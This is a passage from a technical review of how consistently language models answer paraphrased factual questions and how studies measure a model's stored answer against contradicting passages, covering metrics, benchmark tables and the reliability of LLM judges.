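| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.4% | 15.7% | 18.0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 19.8% | 33.8% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.5% | 3.5% | 32.9% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 0.9% | 4.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97.1% | 0.4% | 5.0% | 40.0% |

However, Llama 3.1 8B got about ten questions right and no longer got three of them right when they were paraphrased, a flip rate nearly three times that of GPT-4.1 (last column). Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the result doesn't support the idea that the model is stable. On TruthfulQA, where it declined only 42.9% of the original questions, its rate of conflicting labels was 29.9%.

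The label "incorrect" can also hide instability, because a model that gives a different wrong name under each wording gets the same label every time. GPT-4.1 mini answered 79.9% of the original questions wrongly. Its rate of conflicting labels is lower than GPT-4.1's, although more of its correct answers flip. The factual results cannot show how often wrong answers change, but for the mathematical benchmarks Faghih and colleagues also compared the numbers given as answers. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B's answers to two randomly chosen wordings of a question had different labels with a probability of 0.17, but were different numbers with a probability of 0.29. For GPT-4.1, which is seldom wrong on GSM8K, the probabilities were 0.08 and 0.10.

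A model can also get two different labels without contradicting itself, for example when it answers Graz to one wording and "I don't know" to another. The rate of conflicting labels therefore doesn't measure contradiction, and a comparison between models should at least report their abstentions and the flip rate of their correct answers.

### Model size and reasoning

Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, with and without a long chain of reasoning before the answer. Averaged over the four benchmarks, larger models had lower mismatch rates, and reasoning lowered the rates further. *RoParQ* found a similar effect of size in the Llama 3.1 family, where XParaCon on general knowledge rose from 2.186 at 8 billion weights to 3.219 at 70 billion, but by only another 0.053 at 405 billion.

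The average over four benchmarks hides an exception for plain factual recall:

| Mismatch rate | SimpleQA, no reasoning | SimpleQA, reasoning | TruthfulQA, no reasoning | TruthfulQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 16.3% | 20.2% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 16.3% | 19.2% | 11.7% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 15.0% | 20.5% | 13.7% | 9.5% |

On SimpleQA, reasoning made all three models less stable and no more accurate. The 32B model went from 4.2% correct to 3.8%. This is likely because reasoning in steps can expose a misconception or redo a calculation, but cannot work out an obscure name or date that the weights do not supply. Reasoning also changed how often the models declined to answer. The 32B model's abstentions rose from 28.0% to 46.1%, close to an even split, so a small change in wording could determine whether it answered. The comparison is slightly inexact because the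 32B model has 1,024 scored questions without reasoning and 840 with it.

Abstention also distorts the effect of model size. Without reasoning, the smallest Qwen 3 model had the lowest mismatch rate of the family on SimpleQA, at 9.1%, but it declined to answer 90.3% of the questions and got none right.

*On Robustness and Reliability* reports a less favourable result for reasoning on multiple-choice questions. In a side experiment, each model wrote five chains of reasoning, and the most common answer was used. Accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, and consistency fell by about 7%.

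### Does paraphrasing the question help the model?

Since models often answer a question correctly in one wording after failing in another, Faghih and colleagues tried a remedy they call self-paraphrasing. They prompted each model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to work out what the user wants, and then give one answer. They report that this improved six of the seven models they tested on a subset of SimpleQA.

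The improvement they refer to is in the share of correct answers out of all questions. GPT-3.5 rose from 9.2% to 12.3% by this measure, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. It was declining far fewer questions, even though the prompt told it to say so if it didn't know. Dividing the correct answers by all attempted answers shows whether the answers themselves got better:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct among attempted |
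|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3% | 39.5 → 68.2% | 18.9 → 15.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8% | 50.0 → 50.2% | 44.1 → 45.4% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4% | 25.5 → 18.9% | 45.0 → 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8% | 39.2 → 54.0% | 9.3 → 9.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0% | 3.7 → 10.8% | 21.3 → 15.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1% | 2.4 → 21.8% | 17.2 → 4.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0% | 48.3 → 76.3% | 5.3 → 5.0% |

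Only three models became more accurate on the questions they answered, and the gain for Llama 3 8B was negligible. GPT-4o improved most on this measure, but Faghih and colleagues count it as the only failure because it declined more questions. GPT-4.1 provides the strongest support for the method, since its correct answers rose by 2.4 points and its wrong answers by 0.2 points.

For the others, self-paraphrasing mostly encouraged guessing. GPT-3.5 attempted an extra 31.8% of the questions, but its correct answers rose by only about a tenth of that. This is worthwhile when a wrong answer does little harm, as in a quiz, but not when someone is checking the dose of a medicine.

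### Results for newer models

All of these studies test models from 2025 or earlier. *On Robustness and Reliability* tests models from the generation of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the newest models in *RoParQ* are Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen 3. Faghih and colleagues test 13 main models, the newest of which are GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3. Their appendix adds a later model, GPT-OSS 20B, but only on the mathematical benchmarks.

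Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, include GPT-5, but with a harsher test. They train a small model to write paraphrases that cause errors. During training it earns its full reward only if DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, accepts the paraphrase as equivalent and a small Qwen model then answers it wrongly. They take the questions that each model answers correctly in the original wording, and count how many it loses under a single paraphrase and how many under at least one of five. These are the results with the smaller of their two paraphrase writers:

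| Model | SimpleQuestions, one paraphrase | SimpleQuestions, any of five | PopQA, one paraphrase | PopQA, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 56.8% | 23.0% | 62.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 23.3% | 56.9% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.1% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 25.3% | 7.3% | 13.3% |

GPT-5 is clearly the most robust of these models, but for a quarter of the SimpleQuestions items it originally answered correctly, it got at least one of five paraphrases wrong. These rates are not comparable with those of Faghih and colleagues, whose paraphrases were not designed to cause errors. The rates may also be too high, because rewarding the paraphrase writer for wrong answers could favor rewordings that slightly change the question and get past the judge. Each of those would count as a failure of the model under test.

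In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) found much less inconsistency. They asked both models 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, 30 times each in the original form and 30 times in each of five variants. They then converted each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction. Average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1.

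The measure is lenient, so this result does not establish near-perfect consistency. It rescales cosine similarity so that two texts with nothing in common by that measure score 0.5. Responses on the same topic tend to have similar vectors even when they disagree, a weakness that Raj and colleagues had noted in a related similarity score. The variants are also not strict paraphrases, since each adds an instruction on how to reason, such as thinking step by step or starting from a prior belief.

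GPT-5 even scored higher across the five variants than across repeats of the identical question, but the two scores are calculated differently. Dalla Pria and colleagues compare individual responses for the repeats, whereas for the variants they average the 30 responses to each one and compare the averages. Averaging removes most of the random variation between responses, so the higher score doesn't mean that GPT-5 handles rewording better than repetition.

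## Why answers change with the wording

Some of the instability described so far would appear even if all wordings were equally hard. A model that is usually right still makes occasional errors, and testing each question in several wordings gives it several chances to make one.

### How much disagreement chance produces

Suppose a model answers each wording of a question correctly with probability *p*, independently of the other wordings. Two wordings agree in correctness when both answers are right or both are wrong. For *k* wordings, this gives:

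agreement between two wordings = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

every-wording accuracy = *p*^*k*

any-wording accuracy = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 0.8, two wordings agree 68% of the time. The other two scores depend on how many wordings the experimenter uses:

| Wordings | Correct under every wording | Correct under at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 2 | 64% | 96% | 32 points |
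| 5 | 33% | 99.97% | 67 points |
| 10 | 11% | over 99.99% | 89 points |

The model is the same in every row, so the gap widens only because there are more attempts. Gaps from studies with different numbers of wordings are therefore not directly comparable.

This weakens the claim by Faghih and colleagues that any-wording accuracy measures latent capability. A model with a 5% chance of answering correctly on each wording would get credit for 34% of such questions with eight wordings and 92% with fifty. In a later paper, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show that as the number of wordings grows, any-wording accuracy approaches the share of questions the model has any chance of answering correctly. A small chance may still reflect something learned, but the score is better read as success within *k* attempts, where *k* is the number of wordings.

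Under deterministic decoding, the model gives the same answer to the same wording, so *p* is the share of all reasonable wordings that get a correct answer. The randomness comes from the experimenter's choice of wordings.

Questions also differ in difficulty. If a model always got 80% of the questions right and always got the rest wrong, its average would be 80%, and so would the shares it got right every time and at least once. Faghih and colleagues therefore give each question its own *p* and average the formulas over the benchmark. GPT-4.1 averaged 37.4% on SimpleQA. If every question had been equally hard, even five wordings would have produced about 0.7% correct every time and 90% at least once. The actual figures were 25.0% and 49.2%, so most of the variation in its results comes from differences between the questions.

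For two wordings, the any-wording and every-wording scores add up to twice the average, so if two models have the same average, the one that is ahead on one score must be behind on the other. With five wordings, the team found that the two scores ranked 53% of 118 nearly tied pairs of models in opposite orders, which is less surprising given the two-wording case. The size of the differences is more informative. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had averages within 0.1 points of each other, but Llama 3 was 10.0 points ahead on getting all five wordings right and 9.3 points behind on getting at least one right.

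### Separating difficulty, wording and noise

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, split the variation in correctness into two parts. Let θ be the share of a question's wordings that the model gets right, and *A* its overall accuracy. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the total variance is *A*(1 − *A*), and

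*A*(1 − *A*) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

where E is the average over questions. The first term on the right is the variation among wordings of the same question. The second is the variation in difficulty between questions. Their measure, paraphrastic consistency, is the probability that two wordings of a question are both right or both wrong:

*P_C* = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

At 80% accuracy, *P_C* can range from 0.68, when every question has a θ of 0.8, to 1, when wording never matters. If *P_C* is 0.90, the wording term is 0.05, which is 31% of the total variance of 0.16.

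The lowest possible *P_C* rises with accuracy and is already 0.905 for a model that is right 95% of the time, so accurate models look consistent almost automatically. On one of the paper's datasets, RoBERTa had a *P_C* of 90.1% and a much simpler model based on short word sequences had 80.9%, but the wording term was about 38% of the total variance for both.

Srikanth and colleagues measured consistency using 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 everyday reasoning problems, such as judging whether a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. In versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million to about 30 billion tokens, consistency and accuracy both rose with more pretraining data. Consistency rose fastest up to 100 million tokens, after which the share of variance due to wording hardly changed.

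Fine-tuning on the task had the opposite effect. With 5% or less of the training examples, the model gave the same answer to every problem, so it was highly consistent but right about half the time. With more examples, it learned to distinguish between problems and became less consistent, which shows that a fall in consistency can be a side effect of learning. When Elazar and colleagues trained a model with ParaRel's consistency loss alone, it also gave consistent but uninformative answers.

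This split has no term for sampling noise, so any noise counts as an effect of wording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, write out the version with three terms:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between wordings of a question + variance between runs of one wording

An experimenter has to run each wording several times to estimate the last term. In the example of the invented lens maker, the four wordings gave Graz, taken here as the correct answer, probabilities of 0.60, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.52. With sampled answers, the variance within this question is 0.250. Differences between the wordings contribute 0.005 of that, or 2%, and the rest is sampling noise. Under deterministic decoding, the model is right under three wordings and wrong under one, so the variance is 0.188 and comes entirely from the wording.

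Faghih and colleagues compared the effect of rewording with the random variation between runs. They asked four models about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K in seven wordings, with five runs per wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to the same question were significantly more likely to differ in correctness if they came from different wordings than if they came from two runs of one wording. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it answered only about 1% of questions correctly.

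Qwen 3 8B's answers on TruthfulQA disagreed 17.2% of the time between wordings and 6.6% of the time between runs. Run-to-run noise affects both comparisons, so wording accounts for roughly 60% of the disagreement between wordings and noise for the other 40%. Trying five wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points, depending on the model and benchmark.

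Some noise remained even with deterministic decoding. When the team ran four model configurations twice on GSM8K with identical settings, 1.2–2.3% of the individual results changed. Because each question had several wordings, the share of its wordings answered correctly changed for 5.5–11.6% of the questions.

Romanou and colleagues estimate that changes in the prompt account for about half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are upper bounds because the team ran each prompt only once. They also reflect many changes besides paraphrasing, such as typos, deleted words, stray quotation marks and added personas.

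Paraphrasing alone usually did little harm to average accuracy. Under the most damaging of three kinds of paraphrase, accuracy averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks fell by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by at most 1.2 points for the open-weight models, but by 5.7 points for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Many individual answers can still change when the average stays steady, as the flip rates for GPT-4.1 showed.

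### Causes that lie in the test

Splitting the variance in answers by source assumes that the rewordings are equivalent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) formally states the condition that all prompt variants must measure the same thing. If a paraphrase changes the question, the calculation counts a difference between two questions as an effect of wording.

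Yu and colleagues show that it is difficult to write varied paraphrases that keep the meaning. On TruthfulQA, their judge accepted 98.7% of the paraphrases by Qwen 3 8B, but many were close to copies. Qwen 2.5 3B varied the wording much more, and the judge accepted only 64.7% of its paraphrases. Training that model as a paraphrase writer raised the acceptance rate to 87.5%. Human annotators accepted 83% of a sample of 500 pairs.

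If people also rejected everything the judge rejected, about 5% of the paraphrases it accepted would change the question's meaning, and roughly a fifth of the questions would have at least one such paraphrase among their five. GPT-5 failed on at least one paraphrase for 14.6% of the TruthfulQA questions it had first answered correctly, so changes of meaning could account for much of its failure rate. Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 87.0%, which is too high for changes of meaning to explain most of it.

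Paraphrases that change a question's meaning can also lower average accuracy, which random differences between wordings would not do. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B lost 6 to 10 points on reworded science questions from the ARC benchmark. The new wordings must have been harder for the models overall, perhaps because the paraphrases altered some questions or used more difficult language, or because the models had memorised the originals.

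The scoring method can also make a model appear more sensitive to wording than it is. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They trace much of the reported sensitivity to two scoring methods. One compares the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers instead of letting it write its own. The other accepts only particular strings, so it can count the same answer phrased differently as a change.

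Their experiment varied the template around the question more than the question itself. Templates may have a stronger effect, since *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) finds that they influence a model's token scores more than the question does. A benchmark that changes both at once can't show that paraphrasing caused the result.

Scoring may also affect some of the results from Yu and colleagues. They used an LLM judge for SimpleQuestions and TruthfulQA but exact matching for PopQA. DeepSeek-R1 lost far more of its correct answers on PopQA than on SimpleQuestions, and some of the extra losses could be correct answers that were worded differently.

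### Causes that may lie in the model

These testing problems do not explain all the variation that Faghih and colleagues found, because they scored free answers by meaning and had people check a sample of the paraphrases. There is much less direct evidence about what happens inside the model.

**Rarely seen facts.** A model that has seen a fact only a few times may only weakly prefer the right answer. The wording term θ(1 − θ) is largest when the model gets half of the wordings right, and zero when it gets none or all of them right. Answers should therefore vary most for partly learned facts, while the model should fail consistently on the rarest ones.

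The benchmark results fit this account. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, the outcome depended on the wording for 6% of questions in the median model, compared with 55% on TruthfulQA. Most models got the SimpleQA questions wrong under every wording. But the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so a direct test would compare facts of the same type that occur more and less often in the training text.

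**Word associations.** A phrase may steer a model towards a word that often accompanies it, whatever the question asks. Srikanth and colleagues tested a related idea by training a version of RoBERTa on only part of each problem, so that it could succeed only through telltale words. On the problems where this version failed, the full model was still inconsistent, with a *P_C* between 84.0% and 93.5% on three datasets. On two of the datasets, it was less consistent on these problems than on those the partial version solved, and on the third it was more consistent. Telltale words therefore cannot explain all of the inconsistency, at least for an older model on a reasoning task.

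Qwen 2.5 3B computes its answers in successive stages called layers. Yu and colleagues converted the state of each layer into scores for possible answers. In one example using the original question, the score for "Greek", the correct answer, rose in the later layers. One paraphrase led to "film" and another to "English". The answer "film" suggests that the model lost information about what kind of answer the question required. But the last layers produce the final answer, so a shift in their scores largely reflects that answer and does not identify why it changed.

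Yu and colleagues also found that when a paraphrase caused an error, the model's internal representation of the question and answer together was further from that of the original pair. This is also weak evidence, because a different answer tends to increase the distance by itself. Harmful and harmless paraphrases had much the same sentence length and grammatical depth. The researchers conclude that the features that make a model vulnerable remain unknown.

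**Contradictory training text.** When training documents disagree, like those about the invented lens maker, the model can give two names almost equal probability, but other kinds of weak learning can have the same effect. The fictional biographies used by Pham and colleagues could be used to test whether contradiction is a cause, because the experimenters know which facts they contradicted. If it is, rewording should change more answers about people with conflicting biographies than about people with a single biography.

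Translating a question replaces nearly every word in it. The model may also have read less about the subject in the second language. Names may change too, so the grader must recognise Vienna and Wien as the same answer. To isolate the effect of switching languages, an experimenter would need to compare disagreement between languages with disagreement among paraphrases within each language. Faghih and colleagues tested only English questions, so their estimates for wording and noise may not apply to translations.

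### What training for consistency achieves

Yu and colleagues also used their difficult paraphrases as training data. They paired each accepted paraphrase of a question from the SimpleQuestions training set with the correct answer, then fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B on these pairs. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Four models wrote eight paraphrases of each test question, and the judge removed those that changed the meaning. Every-wording accuracy rose by 3.3 to 12.6 points, depending on the paraphrase writer and the benchmark. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.2 points, while any-wording accuracy fell by 1.3 to 6.1 points. The gains also appeared on paraphrases by models other than the one that wrote the training data.

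These are the results with paraphrases by DeepSeek-V3, rearranged to show how many questions the model got right under none, some or all of the wordings:

| | Never right | Sometimes right | Always right | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions, before | 58.0% | 36.3% | 5.7% | 21.6% |
| SimpleQuestions, after | 64.0% | 17.6% | 18.3% | 26.3% |
| PopQA, before | 73.5% | 20.4% | 6.1% | 15.9% |
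| PopQA, after | 75.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 17.9% |

On SimpleQuestions, training halved the share of questions that the model answered correctly under some wordings but not others. About two-thirds of the net change went to questions it always answered correctly, and one-third to questions it never did. Yu and colleagues interpret this as the model more reliably answering questions it could already answer, while gaining little new knowledge. The share of questions answered correctly under at least one wording fell, which supports this interpretation, although some of the lost successes may have been lucky guesses.

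The rise in average accuracy shows that training did more than make the answers uniform, but the model may not have become better at recalling facts. It was trained on correct SimpleQuestions answers, so it may have learned which answers are common in that dataset. On PopQA, learning to give short names in the expected form could raise an exact-match score without improving recall. It is also unclear how much the paraphrases contributed, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the original questions and their answers. When Elazar and colleagues included a similar control for ParaRel, it accounted for almost half of the gain in consistency.

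Larger models typically answer more questions correctly under every wording, and also more under at least one wording. When Faghih and colleagues compared models with the next size up in the same family on MMLU, average every-wording accuracy rose from 47.0% to 56.1% and any-wording accuracy from 85.8% to 90.4%. The fine-tuned Qwen model improved only in every-wording accuracy, which suggests that its training mainly made answers more uniform.

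The fine-tuned model's scores measure only whether its answers are correct, not whether its wrong answers also became more consistent across rewordings. If the wrong answers did become more consistent, a user who rewords a question to check an answer would see fewer of the disagreements that can reveal an error.

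## Establishing the stored answer and scoring the response to a conflict

In a conflict test, the experimenter first establishes the model's stored answer, then decides which answer each response gives once the prompt includes a contradicting passage. Mistakes in either step distort any conflict benchmark's published rates.

### Ways to find the stored answer

The simplest way to establish a model's stored answer is to ask once without a passage. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) gives the model an unfinished sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and takes whatever it generates as the stored answer. It then repeats the query after a passage that contradicts this answer. The method also works when the stored answer is wrong, because the passage only has to contradict the model.

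*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) keeps only known items, which the model answers correctly on one clean prompt. The benchmark's correct answer can then serve as the stored answer, but such a test cannot show whether models give up false stored answers more easily than true ones.

Some experiments assume, without checking, that the model has stored the correct answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5's own answer differed from the benchmark's on 351 of 1,000 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, and on 204 of 1,000 from PopQA. Some of these differences may reflect alternative correct answers or facts that have changed. Even so, many passages written to contradict the benchmark's answer would not have contradicted GPT-5's.

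Asking a model the same question repeatedly reduces the risk of mistaking a lucky guess for a stored answer. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, started with 150 multiple-choice questions on psychology, economics and health. A language model judged that 142 of them could support a plausible false claim. From those, the team kept the 86 that each of five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

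The number of repeats matters for such a filter. If a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on each try, it will get at least four out of five right about 34% of the time, but at least 16 out of 20 only about 5% of the time.

Augenstein describes a graded alternative to passing or failing an item, called semantic entropy. The experimenter samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and computes

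H = −Σ_k *s_k* ln *s_k*

where *s_k* is the share of answers in group *k*. Ten answers of "Graz" give zero. Six of "Graz", three of "Linz" and one of "Salzburg" give 0.90 nats, so the experimenter can report results for firm and wavering answers separately.

### Conflicts that contradict nothing stable

Asking the same question many times does not show whether the answer changes with rewording. For Varnholt Optics, the invented lens maker, the model completed the unfinished sentence with Linz but answered the direct questions with Graz. If an experimenter records Linz as the stored answer and then asks a direct question after a passage about Graz, the model will seem to follow the passage, even though it would have answered Graz without it.

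This could affect many items. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 failed at least one paraphrase of about a third of the SimpleQA questions it had first answered correctly, sometimes because it declined to answer. A filter that asks each question only once would have kept all of these questions. Adding a passage also changes the prompt, so it could change such an answer regardless of what the passage says. An experimenter can estimate this effect by adding an irrelevant passage of similar length and counting how many answers change.

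*Task Matters* uses a stricter filter. The model must give the same answer under every prompt variation with deterministic decoding, and must also reject the rival answer. The second condition matters because models tend to agree with whatever a yes/no question suggests. A model that says yes to "Is Varnholt Optics in Graz?" might also say yes when asked about Linz. *Task Matters* acknowledges that the filter only reduces this problem, and treats the items that pass as a lower bound on what the model has stored.

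### Stricter filters leave different facts

A strict filter removes weakly held answers, which are probably the ones a passage changes most easily. Suppose a model has 60 strongly held answers and 40 weakly held ones, and it follows a contradicting passage on 24 of the strongly held answers and 32 of the others. Its context-following rate is 56%. If a stricter filter removes the 40 weakly held answers, the same model's rate falls to 40%.

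Some evidence supports the assumption behind this example. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* reports that a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model was less easily swayed about a subject when the subject and its answer appeared together more often in the training data. The correlation was weak, at −0.23.

Studies also differ in whose knowledge they use to filter questions. Luo and colleagues kept only questions that all five models passed, which let them compare the models on identical questions but limited the comparison to facts that even the weakest model knew. *Task Matters* builds a separate set for each model, and the set for GPT-5.2 is the largest. Each set better reflects what its model knows, but a difference between two models may then come partly from the questions. Rates from studies with different filters should not be combined in one ranking.

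### Asking for the stored answer with the passage in view

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tried to get both answers from a single prompt. Their method, Context-Driven Decomposition, gives the model a passage and a question and asks it to work through five steps:

1. Extract the answer that the passage implies.
2. State the answer from its own internal knowledge.
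3. Compare the two answers.
4. If they conflict, isolate the premises responsible and check them against established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and give a final answer.

The answer in the second step is not unaided, because the passage is still in the input and the model has just written out the supplied answer. Both can change the probabilities for the next words. A model that would have said Graz without the passage may therefore report Salzburg as its own knowledge, and the conflict is not recorded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe asking the question separately, without the passage, as a direct extension of their work.

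They did run a closed-book prompt, but as a baseline for accuracy. The test set has 2,250 questions whose passages Gemini 2.5 Flash had altered, for example by swapping a name or shifting a date. These are the same model's results:

| Prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 44.7% |
| Altered passage, ordinary prompt | 63.0% |
| Altered passage, told to override it where it conflicts with established facts | 73.5% |
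| Altered passage, five steps | 78.1% |

The model did better with an altered passage than with none. Chen and colleagues suggest that many alterations left other evidence for the correct answer in place. A correct response in this test therefore doesn't show that the model used its stored knowledge, because it may have found the answer in the passage.

The accuracy gain from the five steps does not depend on whether the second step is a true closed-book answer. The simple instruction to override the passage produced about two-thirds of the gain. The five steps also lowered accuracy on unaltered passages, from 84.9% with the ordinary prompt to 67.2%.

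Claims about which source controlled the answer need more support. Chen and colleagues tested whether the written steps mattered by inserting the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into them. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, but the accuracy of three Claude models changed by no more than about 7% of its original value. The test therefore provides little evidence that the written comparison determined the Claude models' answers. Gemini's drop is also hard to interpret, because the inserted sentence contains both a promise to trust the passage and a false claim that no conflict exists.

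### Counting the responses

Most studies sort responses into stored answers, supplied answers and everything else. Suppose that 100 conflict items produce 30 stored answers, 50 supplied answers and 20 other responses. The two usual scores are:

memorization ratio = stored / (stored + supplied) = 30 / 80 = 37.5%

context-following rate = supplied / all items = 50 / 100 = 50%

The memorization ratio leaves out the 20 other responses, so subtracting it from 100% gives 62.5% and not the context-following rate. Two models can match on one score and be far apart on the other:

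| | Stored | Supplied | Other | Memorization ratio | Context-following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 50 | 20 | 37.5% | 50% |
| Model B | 6 | 10 | 84 | 37.5% | 10% |
| Model C | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Model B might be declining to answer nearly every question, and its memorization ratio would not show this. Its 84 other responses could equally be third answers or formatting failures. Luo and colleagues, for instance, count empty and malformed outputs as "other". The simplest safeguard is to publish all three counts.

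Readers also need to check the denominator of the memorization ratio. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* describes the ratio as the proportion of conflict examples on which the model keeps its prior answer. Taken literally, this description would give Model A a ratio of 30%.

### What persuasion and susceptibility scores add

The same paper objects that a memorization ratio usually gives one number for a whole benchmark and covers only passages that contradict the model. It proposes two scores based on answer probabilities. One is the persuasion score from the first section, written here as ψ(*c*, *q*), which measures how far a context *c* moves the distribution over answers to a question *q*. The other, the susceptibility score, belongs to the question. It is the average persuasion score over possible contexts, weighted by how likely each context is:

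χ(*q*) = Σ_c P(*c*) · ψ(*c*, *q*) = H(*A* | *q*) − H(*A* | *C*, *q*)

Here H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the answer. The right-hand side is how much knowing the context reduces that uncertainty. The two forms are equal only if P(*a* | *q*), the baseline in the persuasion score, is the average of the model's distributions over all the contexts. Nguyen and colleagues describe the persuasion score as a comparison with the question alone, which generally gives a somewhat different number.

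Suppose two passages about Varnholt Optics are equally likely, one naming Graz and the other Salzburg, and the model chooses only between these cities. If it gives the city named in the passage a probability of 0.90 each time, the average probability of each city is 0.50 and the susceptibility is 0.37 nats. If it gives Graz 0.98 after the Graz passage and 0.90 after the Salzburg passage, the susceptibility is about 0.015 nats. Deterministic decoding would then return Graz both times, so counting answers would miss this small effect.

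The paper reports both scores for six Pythia models, using 122 relations, each with 100 subjects and 600 short contexts. Half of the subjects were invented. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, susceptibility scores were significantly lower for real subjects than for invented ones in 73 of the 122 relations with open questions, and in 61 with yes/no questions.

The scores only partly agree with counts of answers. For 59% of the open questions but only 34% of the yes/no questions, contexts that made this model give the supplied answer had significantly higher persuasion scores than contexts that did not. Subjects with a high memorization ratio tended to have low susceptibility, but those with a low ratio could have high or low susceptibility. If the model is unsure to begin with, a passage can change its top answer while barely shifting the probabilities.

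The experiments computed these scores from the probabilities of the next token rather than of whole answers. If the stored answer is New York and the supplied answer is New Orleans, both may begin with the same token, and the score may not reflect the change. A passage could also make the model start its reply with "The" instead of a name, which would raise the score without changing the answer. Nguyen and colleagues offer a way to compute probabilities for complete answers from a prepared list. Chat services that return only text don't supply the probabilities these scores require, so experimenters who test those services usually have to count answers.

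### Matching strings

To count answers, a program or a person has to grade free text. Chen and colleagues used string matching after converting text to lower case, removing punctuation and mapping known aliases to one name. This deals with simple differences in form but not with meaning. If the stored answer is Graz and the supplied answer is Salzburg, a search for the two names would produce these results:

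| Response | Names found | Correct category |
|---|---|---|
| The passage says Salzburg, but the company is in Graz. | Both | Stored |
| It is no longer in Graz. | Graz | Other |
| It is in the capital of Styria. | Neither | Stored |
| It could be Graz or Salzburg. | Both | Other |

Even a few such cases can shift the scores. If 10 of Model A's 20 other responses were stored answers that the program had missed, its memorization ratio would be 44.4% instead of 37.5%.

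A grader that records only correct and incorrect answers loses more information. Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 500 TruthfulQA questions, each with a common misconception as the passage. Gemini answered 15.0% correctly with the ordinary prompt and 62.0% with the five steps. The remaining 38.0% includes hedged answers, refusals and unrelated mistakes, so the team does not treat it as the rate at which the model accepted the misconception. They also did not ask these questions without a passage, so it is unclear how many of the errors the passages caused.

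### Judges that override the reference answer

An LLM judge can recognise aliases and hedges, but it has stored answers of its own. *Task Matters* compared GPT-4o with human graders on 50 responses, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. Kappa was 0.79 between the judge and a human and 0.90 between humans. In one case, the reference answer was "yes", meaning that a toothache can be treated at home. The response agreed but repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

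Lee and colleagues tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. They replaced each reference answer with a wrong one and wrote two responses, one matching the original and one matching the replacement. A judge that follows the reference should accept only the response that matches the replacement. Some replacements were random names or terms of the same type, while others were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5.

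On SciQ, a set of science questions, judges can err by rejecting responses that match the reference answer or by accepting ones that don't. When the reference answer was randomly replaced, GPT-4o accepted only 14.0% of the responses that matched the new reference. The small reasoning model Qwen 3 4B accepted 92.7% of the matching responses, but also accepted 76.0% of the responses that gave the original answer. GPT-5 made few errors of either kind.

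Applying these error rates to Model A gives an idea of the damage. Suppose that the judge must decide whether each response matches the supplied answer, and that it correctly rejects all 20 other responses. The true context-following rate is 50%, but the judges would report:

| Judge | Random replacements | Plausible replacements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 32% |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 69% | 55% |
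| GPT-5 | 52% | 51% |

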